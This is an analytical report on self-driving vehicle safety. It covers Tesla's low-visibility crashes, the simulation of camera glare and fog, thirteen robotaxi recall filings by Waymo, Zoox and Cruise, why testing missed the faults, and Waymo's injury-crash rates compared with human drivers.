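On balance, the case for adding a modern radar is stronger, at least for fog and dust. The public evidence does not show how often Teslas crashed in low visibility with and without radar, which would be the most useful comparison. Tesla could make that comparison with the same cars, because it switched off the radar in older models through a software update.

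Automatic emergency braking might also have prevented some of the crashes, as Jalopnik suggests, but only if its sensors detected the obstacle. NHTSA had planned to require it on new cars from September 2029. In November 2026, the agency postponed the date to September 2031 for large manufacturers because the technology had not progressed as expected, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*.

### Simulating glare and dust in the camera

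Tesla built its degradation detector in 2021, so it knew that poor visibility was a danger. In another statement on NHTSA's list, Tesla claimed that its worldwide fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, or about 200 million miles a day, so its cars must encounter fog and low sun constantly. If its tests fell short, the more likely reasons are that its engineers had not labelled enough of these cases, had accepted alerts that came too late, or had used simulated images that were too clear.

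A simulator has to reproduce what happens inside the camera, not just draw a bright sun. Each pixel counts light as electrons and can hold only a limited number, say 10,000. Suppose a patch of road produces 1,000 electrons in one exposure and the dark back of a truck produces 500. Each count also varies randomly by roughly its square root. When the sun is low, dirt on the windscreen and reflections in the lens scatter sunlight across the picture, enough to add 12,000 electrons to each patch. The camera can compensate by cutting its exposure to a tenth.

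| Situation | Road | Truck | Difference | Random fluctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary light | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 32 |
| Glare, normal exposure | 10,000 (full) | 10,000 (full) | 0 | Hidden |
| Glare, one-tenth exposure | 1,300 | 1,250 | 50 | 36 |
| Simulated sun without scattered light, one-tenth exposure | 100 | 50 | 50 | 10 |

In ordinary light, the difference between truck and road is 16 times the fluctuation. In real glare, it is only 1.4 times the fluctuation, even after the camera has adjusted. If the simulator draws the sun but leaves out the scattered light, the ratio is five, and the simulated car may detect a truck that a real car would miss. Real software combines many pixels and can do better than these ratios, but the simulator's error would remain.

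Tesla claimed in April 2025 that "direct photon counting" eliminates the loss of performance in glare. The name suggests that the driving software receives the raw pixel counts instead of a processed picture. In the same example, an ordinary 8-bit picture would divide the range of 10,000 electrons into 256 steps of about 39, so truck and road would differ by only about one step. Raw counts would preserve the full difference of 50 electrons. But they could not recover anything from a pixel that is already full or remove the random fluctuation, so "eliminates" is probably too strong. They would also do little for a truck hidden in fog. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its tests of the feature and a list of the cars that have it.

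Fog and dust require a different model, because they hide distant objects more than near ones. If visibility is *V* metres, an object *d* metres away keeps a share of its contrast equal to about

e^(−3*d*/*V*)

At a visibility of 100 metres, an object 50 metres away keeps 22% of its contrast and one 100 metres away keeps 5%. A simulator that adds the same grey haze to the whole image might leave 50% at both distances, giving the far object ten times the contrast it should have. A truck on a dirt shoulder can raise a dust cloud that hides the road within a second, and a test with evenly spread dust would not check how quickly the detector responds. Floodwater is also hard to simulate because its appearance to the sensors changes with angle and distance.

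Engineers can avoid some of these difficulties by replaying recordings from real cars. A replay is enough to show when the detector would have raised an alert. Recordings that contain only processed images would be less useful for testing software that uses raw counts.

The pass criterion has to account for the driver's response time. A test that only required an alert before the collision would accept one half a second before impact, which is too late to be useful. At 60 mph, on the assumptions above, the alert should come at least 4.7 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle, and earlier for a driver who does not notice a silent yellow symbol. Engineers would need to measure response times with people who have been using the system for a while, because a volunteer who knows that a test is about to begin is probably more alert than someone half an hour into a routine trip.

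## What recall filings disclose about testing and whether the fixes held

Tesla asked NHTSA to keep confidential many of the answers that might reveal what it had tested. Part 573 recall reports are public, so they are better for comparing how developers found a fault, how quickly they responded and whether the response worked, but they contain much less about testing.

### Thirteen recalls compared

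The table covers Cruise's recall after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, all eight of Waymo's recalls up to November 2026, and four by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. The day count runs from the first event the company acknowledged to the first measure that affected cars in service, counting a pause as a measure. Where a company gave no exact date, the table gives a limit or a range. Details of Waymo's two November recalls come from AutoSpies and other published summaries.

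| Recall | First known event | How it came to light | Days to first mitigation | Type of remedy | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise 23E-086, dragged pedestrian | 2 Oct 2023 | Crash | 24 | Fleet pause, then software | Unknown, as the fleet did not return |
| Waymo 24E-013, towed pickup | 11 Dec 2023 | Crash | 9 | Software | None reported |
| Waymo 24E-049, utility pole | 21 May 2024 | Crash | At most 8 | Software and map | None reported |
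| Waymo 25E-034, chains and gates | 4 Dec 2022 | Crashes and internal review | At most 704 | Software | At least three chain collisions |
| Waymo 25E084, school buses | 22 Sept 2025 | Field monitoring | 44 | Software | Yes, repeatedly |
| Waymo 26E026, floodwater | 20 Apr 2026 | Car swept away | 0 | Operating limits, partly through the map | Cars stuck in Atlanta and San Francisco |
| Waymo 26E035, freeway construction | 11 Apr 2026 | Not stated | At least 9 | Operating limits, then software | 7 entries after the first measures, 11 after the software |
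| Waymo 26E086, closed freeway lanes | 1 Oct 2026 | Not stated | 36 | Operating limits | 3 entries after the first change |
| Waymo 26E087, police hand signals | 8 May 2026 | Crash | About 130 | Software | None reported |
| Zoox 25E-029, car leaving a driveway | 8 Apr 2025 | Crash | 0 | Pause, speed limit, then software | None reported |
| Zoox 25E037, person on the ground | 8 May 2025 | Crash | 0 | Pause, then software | None reported |
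| Zoox 25E090, lane crossings | 26 Aug 2025 | Field monitoring for most cases | 73 | Software, in two updates | First update only partly effective |
| Zoox 26E044, heavy smoke | 20 June 2026 | Car entered a fire scene | 17 to 25 | Operating limits, then software | None reported |

The day count makes a company look slower if it searches its records and finds earlier cases. Waymo's engineers identified the school bus fault in October 2025, and the company later established that the September event had been the first. Zoox has two counts of zero because it stopped all its driverless cars on the day of the crash. Stopping them all was easier for Zoox, which had 270 test vehicles, than it would be for a company carrying passengers in thousands of cars.

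The filings also give the company's account of how problems were discovered. Waymo said its own field monitoring found the first school bus event, while NHTSA recorded "Media Reports" as the reason for its investigation. Waymo did not explain how its safety committee learned of the entries into freeway construction zones. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that Elliot Slade, the passenger who rode through a closed lane in May, said police had chased his car. If so, officers knew about at least one entry while it was happening.

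### What Waymo left out

NHTSA's form has a field for the cause of the defect, but Waymo gave no cause there for any of its first six recalls. The field reads "NR" (not reported) in the three older filings and is blank in the three newer ones, probably because of a new form rather than a change at Waymo. Waymo's filing on chains and gates, dated 12 May 2025, uses the old layout, while Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), dated ten days later, uses the new one.

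Some filings leave the cause field empty but give the cause elsewhere. Waymo used the defect descriptions to list the four conditions for the pole collision and to explain how new predictions had made its cars pass school buses. It explained the least in the flood filing, where it described what the car did but not why the software did it.

The missing cause in Waymo's freeway filings is harder to excuse. Waymo wrote that it had restricted freeway driving in May until it could identify and address the root causes. On 17 June, a day after it began installing the new software, it filed its first report with NHTSA, which left the cause field blank and described the remedy in a single general sentence. Waymo began to resume freeway driving in late June, so by its own rule it should have known the causes by then. The amended report, which NHTSA received on 2 July, added three specific software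 changes, but the cause field was still blank.

NHTSA does not appear to insist that recall filings state a cause. In its reply to the flood filing, it asked for the missing final remedy but did not list the blank cause field among the requirements still to be met.

Waymo wrote even less about testing. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) states that Waymo "developed and evaluated" an update for towed vehicles. Waymo called the pole update "fully-validated", and its school bus filing says that fix followed "successful validation". These phrases do not specify how many scenarios Waymo ran, whether it ran them in simulation or on a track, or what counted as a pass. The filings on chains, floods and freeways do not mention tests of the remedy, and none of the six filings contains the word "simulation".

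Waymo also left out a failure that came after a fix. Austin's school district counted its 20th violation on 1 December 2025, two weeks after every car had the new software and nine days before Waymo filed the recall. In the filing, Waymo listed 12 citations related to the defect, the last on 14 November. Waymo may have concluded that the later violation had a different cause, or it may not yet have known about it. Someone who read only the filing would have thought the violations had stopped.

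### What Zoox and Cruise disclosed about simulation

Zoox disclosed more in 2025. On 8 April that year, one of its empty robotaxis collided with a car in Las Vegas. The robotaxi had been too confident that a car creeping out of a driveway would pull into its lane, when in fact the car stopped. In Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), the company gives this sequence:

1. On the day of the crash, Zoox paused all its driverless cars.
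2. Two days later, it used simulation and analysis to establish that the fault occurred only above 40 mph, and it reopened areas with lower speeds.
3. On 11 April, it confirmed the root cause and began testing an update in simulation and on test vehicles with drivers.
4. On 15 April, the update passed the company's safety clearance process, and within two days every car had it.

Zoox therefore relied on simulation to decide where its cars could drive before it had confirmed the root cause. If the simulated driver crept forward differently from real drivers, the true limit could have been 35 mph, and Zoox would have reopened roads where the fault could still cause a crash. The quick result suggests that Zoox's simulator could represent the situation once engineers knew what to look for. Zoox did not disclose whether anyone had run a similar scenario before the crash.

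A month later in San Francisco, an e-scooter rider hit a stopped Zoox robotaxi and fell beside it. The robotaxi began to move while no longer detecting the rider, but did not touch them. Zoox again reported that it had tested the fix in simulation and on real vehicles. It also wrote that the risk does not arise at higher speeds, citing a separate system that detects impacts and alerts remote staff. But in this case the robotaxi moved even though the rider had hit it. An alert to staff may come too late unless the car also waits for their answer, as the Cruise crash had shown 19 months earlier.

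By the end of the year, companies mentioned simulation less in their filings. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) concerns 62 unnecessary lane crossings at or near intersections. Zoox did not mention simulation but named several root causes, including mislabelled double-parked vehicles, unexpected route changes and clumsy attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic. The last resembles Waymo's school bus fault, in which a feature meant to keep the car from blocking others made it move at the wrong time.

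Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) leaves the cause field blank and does not mention tests. The recall followed a single event, in which an empty robotaxi drove into an active fire scene hidden by heavy smoke. Zoox wrote that it had investigated the root cause but did not say what it found. On this evidence, the blank cause field is not unique to Waymo, although Zoox filled it in three times out of four. Two of those three entries largely repeat the description of the defect.

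Cruise also reported in its 2023 filing that it had run simulations to estimate how often the fault could recur. It said a car with the new software would have stayed still on the night of the crash. In these accounts, the three companies used simulation to measure a known fault or check a repair. None of them described what it had tested before releasing the faulty software or explained why those tests missed the fault.

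### New software, new maps and narrower operating limits

Most of the remedies changed the software. If a change works, it helps wherever the situation arises, but it takes time to write and can break something else. Waymo took nine days to write the change for the towed pickup and about four months to write the one for police hand signals.

Waymo changed its maps for two purposes. After the pole collision, it added road edges marking where the car should not drive. These edges protect only the places where somebody has drawn them, so a new pole would need another update. Waymo also sensibly changed the software to give the car a second defence against the same pole, but the absence of later collisions therefore cannot show which change worked. After the flood in San Antonio, Waymo used the map to keep cars away from certain roads, which tightened their operating limits.

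A company that restricts its vehicles' operating conditions concedes that it cannot currently show that its software handles the excluded ones. Waymo conceded this fairly plainly in its flood filing, when it described the restriction to NHTSA as an interim remedy. A restriction also implies that the earlier limits were wider than the evidence supported.

Suppose a fleet meets 100 deep floods a year and drives into 20 of them. A restriction that avoids 90% of the floods leaves ten encounters and, on average, two cars in the water. That is much safer, but the software still fails in one out of five floods it encounters. The restriction also makes it harder to tell whether the software has improved. Even if it hasn't, the cars have an 11% chance of getting through all ten encounters without a failure, so a year without failures would be weak evidence of a fix.

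A restriction works better the more clearly the company can define where it applies. A car can detect whether it is on a freeway, and Zoox could keep its cars off routes above 40 mph, but a car can't predict which street will flood or where a road crew will put its cones. Waymo tried partial measures against these less predictable hazards three times in 2026, and further failures followed each time. Seven cars entered closed lanes in May after the April measures, cars got stuck in Atlanta a month after the flood restrictions, and three cars entered closures three days after the change of 6 November. Nobody has reported cars entering closures during the periods when Waymo kept its driverless cars off freeways entirely.

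### How to interpret failures after a fix

"None reported" in the table can be good evidence that a fix held or almost none, depending on how often the cars have since met the same situation. Waymo's cars had driven more than 10 million miles by the time of the recall over the towed pickup, and about 170 million by December 2025. If they meet such a vehicle once every 10 million miles, they should have met about 16 more by then, and the absence of a known repeat would be a good sign. But a single encounter is a poor basis for estimating that rate. If the true rate is one in 400 million miles, the corrected software had probably not met another by then. The recall over police hand signals is too recent to judge, because the last cars received the fix in November 2026.

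School buses and freeway closures are common, so a failed fix soon becomes apparent. In December 2025, Waymo believed its software changes around school buses were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The Straits Times later reported that NHTSA had found that most of the incidents it knew of happened after the fix.

Waymo may have tested its fixes only against the events it knew about, not against the wider class of similar events. Alternatively, the fixes may have worked and later events may have had different causes.

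For the school buses, the January case in Austin directly supports the second reading, because the update could not have corrected the remote agent's wrong answer. NHTSA has not reached a conclusion. Its recall query is meant to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports", according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

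But a different cause is a better defense of the update than of the validation. Children face the same danger whether a car passes a school bus because of a bad prediction, a misread light or a remote agent's mistake. Waymo said its update included other improvements around school buses, so it was not looking only at the one fault. Testing the whole encounter, including the role of remote staff, could have exposed the other causes before Waymo declared the problem solved.

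The first reading fits the freeway entries better. The June remedy addressed both how the cars recognized construction zones and how they ranked hazards, but the cars did much the same thing again in the autumn. Waymo now attributes the second recall to "unusual circumstances", which may mean that the later closures differed from the earlier ones. Testing on a wider set of closures is meant to cover such differences.

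Thirteen known entries are also too few to validate a fix. If the corrected software fails at a fraction *r* of closures, it has a (1 − *r*)^*n* chance of passing *n* independent tests. With 13 tests, that chance falls to 5% only when *r* reaches 21%, so even 13 passes would leave open a failure rate of one in five. The 13 entries also happened on only three dates. If each date supplied one distinct situation, three passes would rule out only failure rates above 63%. Waymo's engineers presumably varied the scenes they reconstructed, but the variations may still share the features that made the original three situations solvable.

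Waymo's June recall covered only the fifth generation of its driving system. The November recall added the sixth generation and covers 617 more vehicles. The June fix might have worked on the cars Waymo developed it for, but only if all 11 autumn entries involved cars outside the June recall. That would be an unusually high concentration of failures in a small part of the fleet. The published accounts don't give each car's generation, and Waymo could settle the question by disclosing it.

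Like Waymo, Zoox needed more than one attempt to fix its problem. Zoox wrote that its November 2025 update had addressed only "a portion" of its lane crossings. It kept monitoring the cars, wrote a second update and installed it three days before filing the recall. Waymo filed its school bus recall after its first update, before it had dealt with the remaining causes. Because of this difference in timing, Zoox's record shows one completed remedy, while Waymo's shows a federal investigation into a possible failure.

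### Why recall counts are a poor measure of safety

The June freeway recall was Waymo's sixth, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*, and the two in November brought the total to eight. Zoox had issued five by July 2026. One of these, in March 2025, covered 258 vehicles and followed two incidents, according to The Robot Report's *Zoox issues voluntary software recall for 258 vehicles* (2025). Zoox's largest recall covered 332 vehicles and Waymo's covered 4,488. Based on those figures, Zoox has had about eight times as many recalls per vehicle, but this ratio doesn't measure which company drives more safely.

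Each recall covers a fault, however many crashes it caused, and companies differ in when they file. Zoox recalled its software after one car moved beside a fallen rider without touching them. Waymo filed after a single collision with a pole, but it had reported 16 collisions with chains and gates before it filed a recall for them. Companies also decide how to group faults. Zoox put several root causes into one recall over lane crossings, while Waymo's entries into closed freeway lanes led to two recalls because they continued after the first remedy.

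Recall counts can make a company that finds and repairs more faults look less safe. Suppose two companies each have ten dangerous faults in their software. One monitors its cars closely, repairs eight of the faults and files eight recalls. The other finds and repairs only two, so it files a quarter as many recalls but still has eight faults on the road, compared with two for the first company. Real recall records can mislead in the same way. For example, Tesla has filed no recall over driving in low visibility, although NHTSA has linked nine crashes to the problem, one of them fatal.

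Pressure from the regulator also affects the number of recalls. Waymo discussed the towed pickup with NHTSA on five dates before it filed, and wrote that it was filing to meet its "notification obligations". Zoox's safety committee decided to file its smoke recall after talks with NHTSA that began in June, and the agency sent its letter about emergency scenes the next day. The recall became public soon after the letter, and *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke* (Campbell, 2026) mentioned the two together.

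Ecoloauto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* reported that Waymo favours further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to software that changes over time. That is reasonable, because developers correct many small faults in routine updates, and if each correction required a recall, the number of recalls would mostly reflect how often they update. But when Waymo files a recall, it has to date the events, describe the defect and name a remedy that NHTSA can later examine. Without the school bus filing, the agency would have had no declared fix to compare with the later violations.

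## Whether the situations were absent from testing or known and handled badly

Companies rarely say in recall filings what they tested, but crash records, investigation files and the fixes make some of the five explanations more likely than others. In most cases, the company knew about the general situation, such as a stopped school bus, floodwater or a construction zone. Its tests more often lacked a particular combination of ordinary conditions, or a rule that would have counted the car's behaviour as a failure.

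### How the cases divide among the five explanations

In the table, "high" confidence means a company or investigator has published direct evidence for the explanation. "Medium" means the explanation follows from how the vehicle behaved, and "low" means another explanation fits about as well.

| Case | Situation known beforehand? | Most likely explanation | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
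| Uber, pedestrian in Tempe | Yes | Misjudged frequency | Uber trained operators for such crossings | Medium |
| Tesla, crossing trucks | By the second crash | Missing scenario | Tesla designed Autopilot's steering for roads without cross traffic | Low |
| Cruise, person under the car | Probably not | Missing scenario, misjudged frequency | Internal messages, and the car moved off at once | Medium |
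| Waymo, towed pickup | Probably not | Missing scenario | Two cars made the same prediction error | Medium |
| Waymo, utility pole | Yes | Missing scenario | Four conditions had to coincide | Medium |
| Waymo, chains and gates | By the later collisions | Inaccurate model | Thin barriers are hard to simulate | Low |
| Waymo, school buses before the fix | Yes | Regression, wrong pass criterion | Waymo traced the fault to one release | High for the regression |
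| Waymo, school buses after the fix | Yes | Missing scenario, inaccurate model | A remote agent gave a wrong answer | Low |
| Waymo, power cut | Yes, for single cars | Missing scenario | Requests from many cars overloaded the staff | Medium |
| Waymo, child in Santa Monica | Yes | Wrong pass criterion | Waymo judged the reaction, not the approach speed | Low |
| Waymo, floodwater | Yes | Wrong pass criterion | The car detected water, slowed and drove in | Medium |
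| Waymo, police hand signals | Yes | Missing scenario | The car obeyed until it lost sight of the officer | Medium |
| Waymo, closed freeway lanes | Yes | Missing scenario, wrong pass criterion | Entries continued after a software fix | Medium |
| Cruise and Waymo, emergency scenes | Yes | Missing scenario, wrong pass criterion | Failures continued after closed-course tests | Low |
| Tesla, low visibility | Yes | Wrong pass criterion, inaccurate model | Tesla had a detector, but it warned too late | Low |

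The robotaxi that fell into a pit in Chongqing is not in the table because nobody has published whether it failed to detect the barricades or the pit.

Nine of the 15 rows list a missing scenario, but in most of those the company knew about the general situation. For example, Waymo had prepared its cars for police hand signals but probably had not tested them with a bus between the car and the officer.

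The evidence of prior knowledge is strongest for school buses, floods and construction zones. In its school bus filing with NHTSA, Waymo described cars that were already "stopped or stopping" for a bus when they drove on. In its flood filing, it described a response to water that the car had detected. According to NHTSA's letter about that recall, Waymo decided to "increase" its weather-related constraints, so it must have had some already. Waymo gave NHTSA two reasons for the freeway entries. One was that the software put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, which means that it was already weighing construction zones against them.

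Cruise may not have considered the possibility of a person under the vehicle. No public document shows that it had decided what the car should do in that case. Koopman quotes an internal statement that nobody could reasonably expect a pedestrian to "flip over the adjacent car and wind up in our lane". That statement, like the "insane hypothetical" messages, is about the moments before the impact, so it is weak evidence about whether Cruise tested for a trapped person. Koopman concludes that a developer's sense of what is reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering.

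### The argument that rare situations are the main problem

Koopman argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that automated vehicles face a "heavy tail" of rare situations, so many that their combined risk is too large to ignore. He compares the problem to Powerball, where the odds of winning the grand prize are about 1 in 292 million. Someone who studied the results of a million tickets would probably never see a grand prize and might conclude that it did not exist.

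A heavy tail of rare faults makes it much harder to improve a fleet by fixing each failure as it appears. Suppose one fleet has ten faults that each cause a failure once every million miles, and another has 1,000 faults that each cause one every 100 million miles. Both fleets fail once every 100,000 miles. Each then drives 50 million miles, and engineers fix every fault that appears. The first fleet will almost certainly have no faults left. In the second, each fault has a 61% chance of not appearing over that distance, so about 600 remain and the fleet still fails about once every 165,000 miles. Even after 200 million miles, about 135 faults would remain.

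New cities add more situations to the list, and Koopman's examples include chairs that residents put out to reserve parking spaces, streets closed for foot races, and students who run across traffic from a bus just before classes start. Ordinary things can also combine into rare situations. A car should stop at a fixed stop sign and continue when the way is clear, even if someone is resting a hand on the pole. But if a road worker is holding the pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign round. Any reasonable test set includes people, poles and stop signs, but the correct response depends on how they are combined.

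Waymo presents its World Model as an answer to this problem, arguing that simulators trained only on a company's own road data learn from limited experience.

Koopman doubts that any company can catch every rare situation, and thinks that catching enough of them is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all. He therefore considers remote assistance essential. For it to work, the car has to request help when it needs it, and the remote agent has to understand the situation, have the time and means to act, and avoid mistakes. Several of these conditions were not met in the cases above. The Cruise robotaxi moved without waiting for help, agents could not answer quickly enough during the San Francisco power cut, and an agent in Austin wrongly told a car that a school bus had no active signals.

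Koopman defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, however common it is on real roads. He acknowledges that, by this definition, every mistake without an equipment defect involves an edge case. The definition is useful for deciding what to train on next, but an argument based on it cannot establish whether a situation was absent from testing, because a company may train its software on few flooded roads and still test it on many.

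### The argument that companies mishandled known situations

Koopman also emphasizes failures in situations that were known but handled badly. *The Waymo School Bus Problem* argues that Waymo treated stopped school buses as within its operating limits, handled them wrongly, and should have excluded them once the violations appeared. Koopman suspected that a major software change was responsible, possibly a move to a single learned model (end-to-end learning). Waymo traced the fault to a software change, though not necessarily the one he suspected.

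He also argues that Waymo's explanation does not match the videos. Many show cars that never visibly stopped or slowed, so they cannot have stopped for the bus and then moved to get out of its way. This is a good objection, but Waymo linked only 12 citations to the defect, while Atlanta and Austin had together recorded 25 violations by mid-November 2025. The videos therefore suggest that the cars had other faults too, not that Waymo's account of those 12 was wrong.

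After the freeway recall of June 2026, Koopman broadened the criticism in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*. He wrote that with school buses, floods and construction zones, Waymo kept driving after a quick fix and more failures followed. He asked why anyone should trust the next fix, and the 11 freeway entries that autumn made the question more pressing.

The three cases are less alike than Koopman's argument suggests. Waymo first responded to floods and freeway closures by restricting where its cars could drive, so the failure of those restrictions reveals little about how the company tests software. The school bus update of November 2025 and the freeway update of June 2026 are better evidence, because both changed the driving software and were followed by failures. Koopman also counts the school bus update and the December recall as two failed fixes, but the recall covered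 an update that every car already had.

One way to distinguish missing scenarios from wrong pass criteria is to ask whether a simple "no contact" rule would have caught the failure had the situation been tested. The rule would have caught the collisions with the pole, the chains and the towed pickup, so those situations were probably missing from the tests or inaccurately simulated. It would have passed almost every car that drove past a school bus or into a closed freeway lane, because none of the known cases involved a collision. More scenarios would not have helped in those cases without a stricter rule. Waymo surely uses other rules, but it has not published which ones applied.

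By this measure, missing scenarios or inaccurate models best explain the failures behind Waymo's first three recalls, while pass criteria, priorities and software changes account for more of the failures since 2025, with the recall over police hand signals as an exception. Rarity also does not explain the later failures well, since school buses and roadworks are part of ordinary driving.

### What Waymo's claims about simulation cover

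Waymo says that its software drives billions of miles in simulation, "mastering complex scenarios long before it encounters them on public roads". At the recorded rate of about one school bus citation per 1.2 million miles, a billion simulated miles with the August 2025 software would have produced more than 800 violations. This estimate assumes that the simulated roads had as many school buses as real ones, that each run continued until the bus folded its stop arm, and that the test counted moving off early as a failure. Either some of these assumptions are wrong, or Waymo simulated far fewer miles with that release. It does not publish the simulated mileage for each release.

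The announcement of the World Model includes 14 captioned examples of extreme weather, dangerous events and unusual objects, such as a tornado, a lion and a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex. Only one, a flooded cul-de-sac, closely resembles a failure described above. None shows a stopped school bus, an officer directing traffic or a coned-off freeway lane. The examples are a demonstration, not a list of tests. Waymo's engineers could probably create all three missing situations, because they can change the road layout, the traffic signals and the behaviour of other road users.

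Waymo says that long simulations are harder to compute and to keep stable, and it has built a more efficient version of the model for them. This could matter for the school bus failures, because a school bus test may need to run for a minute. Waymo also describes replaying a drive to find out whether the car could have driven "more confidently instead of yielding". Such tests can reduce needless stops, but in the school bus failures the cars yielded too little, so engineers would also need to test for failures to yield.

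The model can also convert ordinary video into simulated camera and lidar data. Waymo could use this to turn footage from Austin's bus cameras into tests. The company claims that this method gives the most realistic results because it starts from real footage. But a bus camera records no lidar data, so the model has to generate them. Lambertenghi and colleagues classify such data as synthetic even when a model has learned their appearance from real measurements. They also note that different simulators can give different results for the same driving system.

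Waymo has also published results from collision-avoidance tests. It compares its cars with a modelled driver who is unimpaired and has "eyes on the conflict", much as it did after the Santa Monica crash. It also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Waymo reports that in simulation its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The first result is less impressive than it sounds, because software that keeps to the speed limit and cannot be drunk avoids many such crashes by driving normally.

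These tests measure whether a car can avoid an imminent collision, not whether it waits for a school bus when nobody is crossing. Crashes caused by people also provide few examples of mistakes that software makes but people rarely do, such as hitting someone and driving on without checking what happened.

### Turning crash reports into test scenarios

Crash reports from automated vehicles are a better source of such mistakes. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (Parashar and Fan, 2026) describes a way to convert these reports into simulated tests. Parashar and Fan, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, started with 2,295 crash reports that companies had filed with NHTSA. They removed those with redacted narratives, which left 1,911, and then kept only the 235 reports of crashes in which each vehicle was going straight, turning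 left or turning right.

They sorted these crashes by road type, the movements of the two vehicles and whether there was a work zone. Of 25 possible combinations, 14 occurred in the data. An algorithm then grouped the crashes into 20 clusters, using these categories and the wording of the narratives. For each cluster, a large language model (GPT-5.2) went through three steps:

1. It rewrote a crash narrative, removing irrelevant details and adapting events that the simulator could not reproduce.
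2. It turned the new narrative into settings for the simulator, such as the map, the speeds and the starting gap between the vehicles.
3. If the first run ended without a collision, it adjusted the settings to make the encounter closer.

Seventeen of the 20 scenarios matched their intended categories, and the other three each had one detail wrong. The third step reduced the smallest gap between the vehicles in 14 of the 16 scenarios that needed it. The remaining four of the 20 had already ended in a collision. All four had a work zone, one of which was included by mistake. Parashar and Fan found that the simulated car reacted less to traffic cones than to larger vehicles and often hit the cones. It also braked too early and wavered in some encounters.

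These results demonstrate the method but reveal little about commercial robotaxis, because the simulated car used a simple formula for following the vehicle ahead. Only nine of the 235 crashes involved work zones, so giving clusters equal weight helped expose a problem that a random sample could easily have missed.

The method's main limitation is that it starts only from failures that have already happened and that companies reported as crashes. Most of the school bus violations and freeway entries are not in the federal data because the vehicles did not hit anything. The filters would probably also exclude collisions with poles and chains, since these do not drive straight or turn. The researchers also measured danger by the gap between vehicles, so a car that passes a school bus at a comfortable distance would score well.

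Parashar and Fan propose using language models to write fictional crash narratives where real ones are unavailable. Their system already did this for one cluster, whose records contained no useful description. Invented crashes could extend testing beyond known failures, but engineers would have to judge which are plausible, as Cruise's staff did when they dismissed an "insane hypothetical".

### Waymo's crash rates compared with human drivers

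The strongest reply to this criticism is that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes on surface streets with police-reported crashes in the same areas, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

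Waymo plots 95% confidence intervals but does not list their limits in the text. The ranges below are calculated from its published percentages and crash totals, assuming the human benchmark is exact.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
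| Air bag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |

These ranges account for chance but not for errors in the benchmark. For example, Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police, and raises the human rate to compensate. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, down from 82%. Waymo's cars also drive empty some of the time, so there are fewer people on board to be hurt. But air bags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which they deployed fell by a similar amount.

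The improvement is smallest for rear-end crashes. Waymo's cars were in 88 such crashes with injuries, against 169 expected, a reduction of 48%.

The data exclude freeways, where cars entered closed lanes, and analysts cited by Quartz noted that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a reliable comparison. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, only about three deaths would occur in 271.3 million miles.

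Koopman objects that earlier software drove most of Waymo's miles, so they are weak evidence about the current version. Waymo replies that dividing the data by version would leave too few crashes to analyse, and that recent miles make up a growing share. About 37% of the miles were driven in the first half of 2026, when cars were also passing school buses, entering floodwater and driving into closed lanes. The low average crash rate therefore comes partly from the same period as these failures.

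In a reply to a reader, Koopman called Waymo's safety claims overstated and predicted that it would take years to establish the overall effect. He is right about deaths and about other companies. But for injuries on the city streets where Waymo drives, the difference from the benchmark is too large for chance or the benchmark's known weaknesses to explain.

### Why a low crash rate and repeated failures can both be true

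A fleet's crash rate is a sum over every situation its cars encounter. Each situation contributes

encounters per mile × chance of a wrong response × chance that the wrong response causes a crash

A car can therefore respond wrongly quite often in one situation without much effect on the total if the situation is uncommon or the mistake usually does no harm.

Suppose the fleet illegally passes a school bus once every 400,000 miles, and one in 1,000 of these violations injures a child. That would add 0.0025 injury crashes per million miles to Waymo's overall rate of 0.67, an increase of less than 0.4%. Over 271.3 million miles, there would be about an even chance that no child had been hurt.

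Figures from Austin suggest that Waymo's cars were better than human drivers at avoiding injuries but worse at obeying this rule. By January 2026, the district had recorded 24 violations by Waymo's cars and more than 7,000 by other vehicles. Koopman compares 24 violations among about 200 Waymo cars, or 12%, with roughly 1% of human drivers. This exaggerates the difference because a robotaxi drives more than a private car. If a robotaxi covers three times the distance, Waymo's violation rate per mile was about four times the human rate. However, nobody has published how often either group met a stopped bus.

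Waymo's crash rates also support an argument for keeping the cars on the road during school hours. If human drivers replaced them, there would be about 0.2 more serious injury crashes per million miles. In the example above, if all the violations happened during school hours, which account for a quarter of the fleet's miles, they would injure 0.01 children per million of those miles. Pausing the cars would then cause about 20 serious injury crashes for each child injury it prevented. For the child injuries prevented to outnumber the serious crashes caused, more than about one violation in 50 would have to injure a child. That is possible, because 24 violations without an injury are compatible with a rate as high as one in eight.

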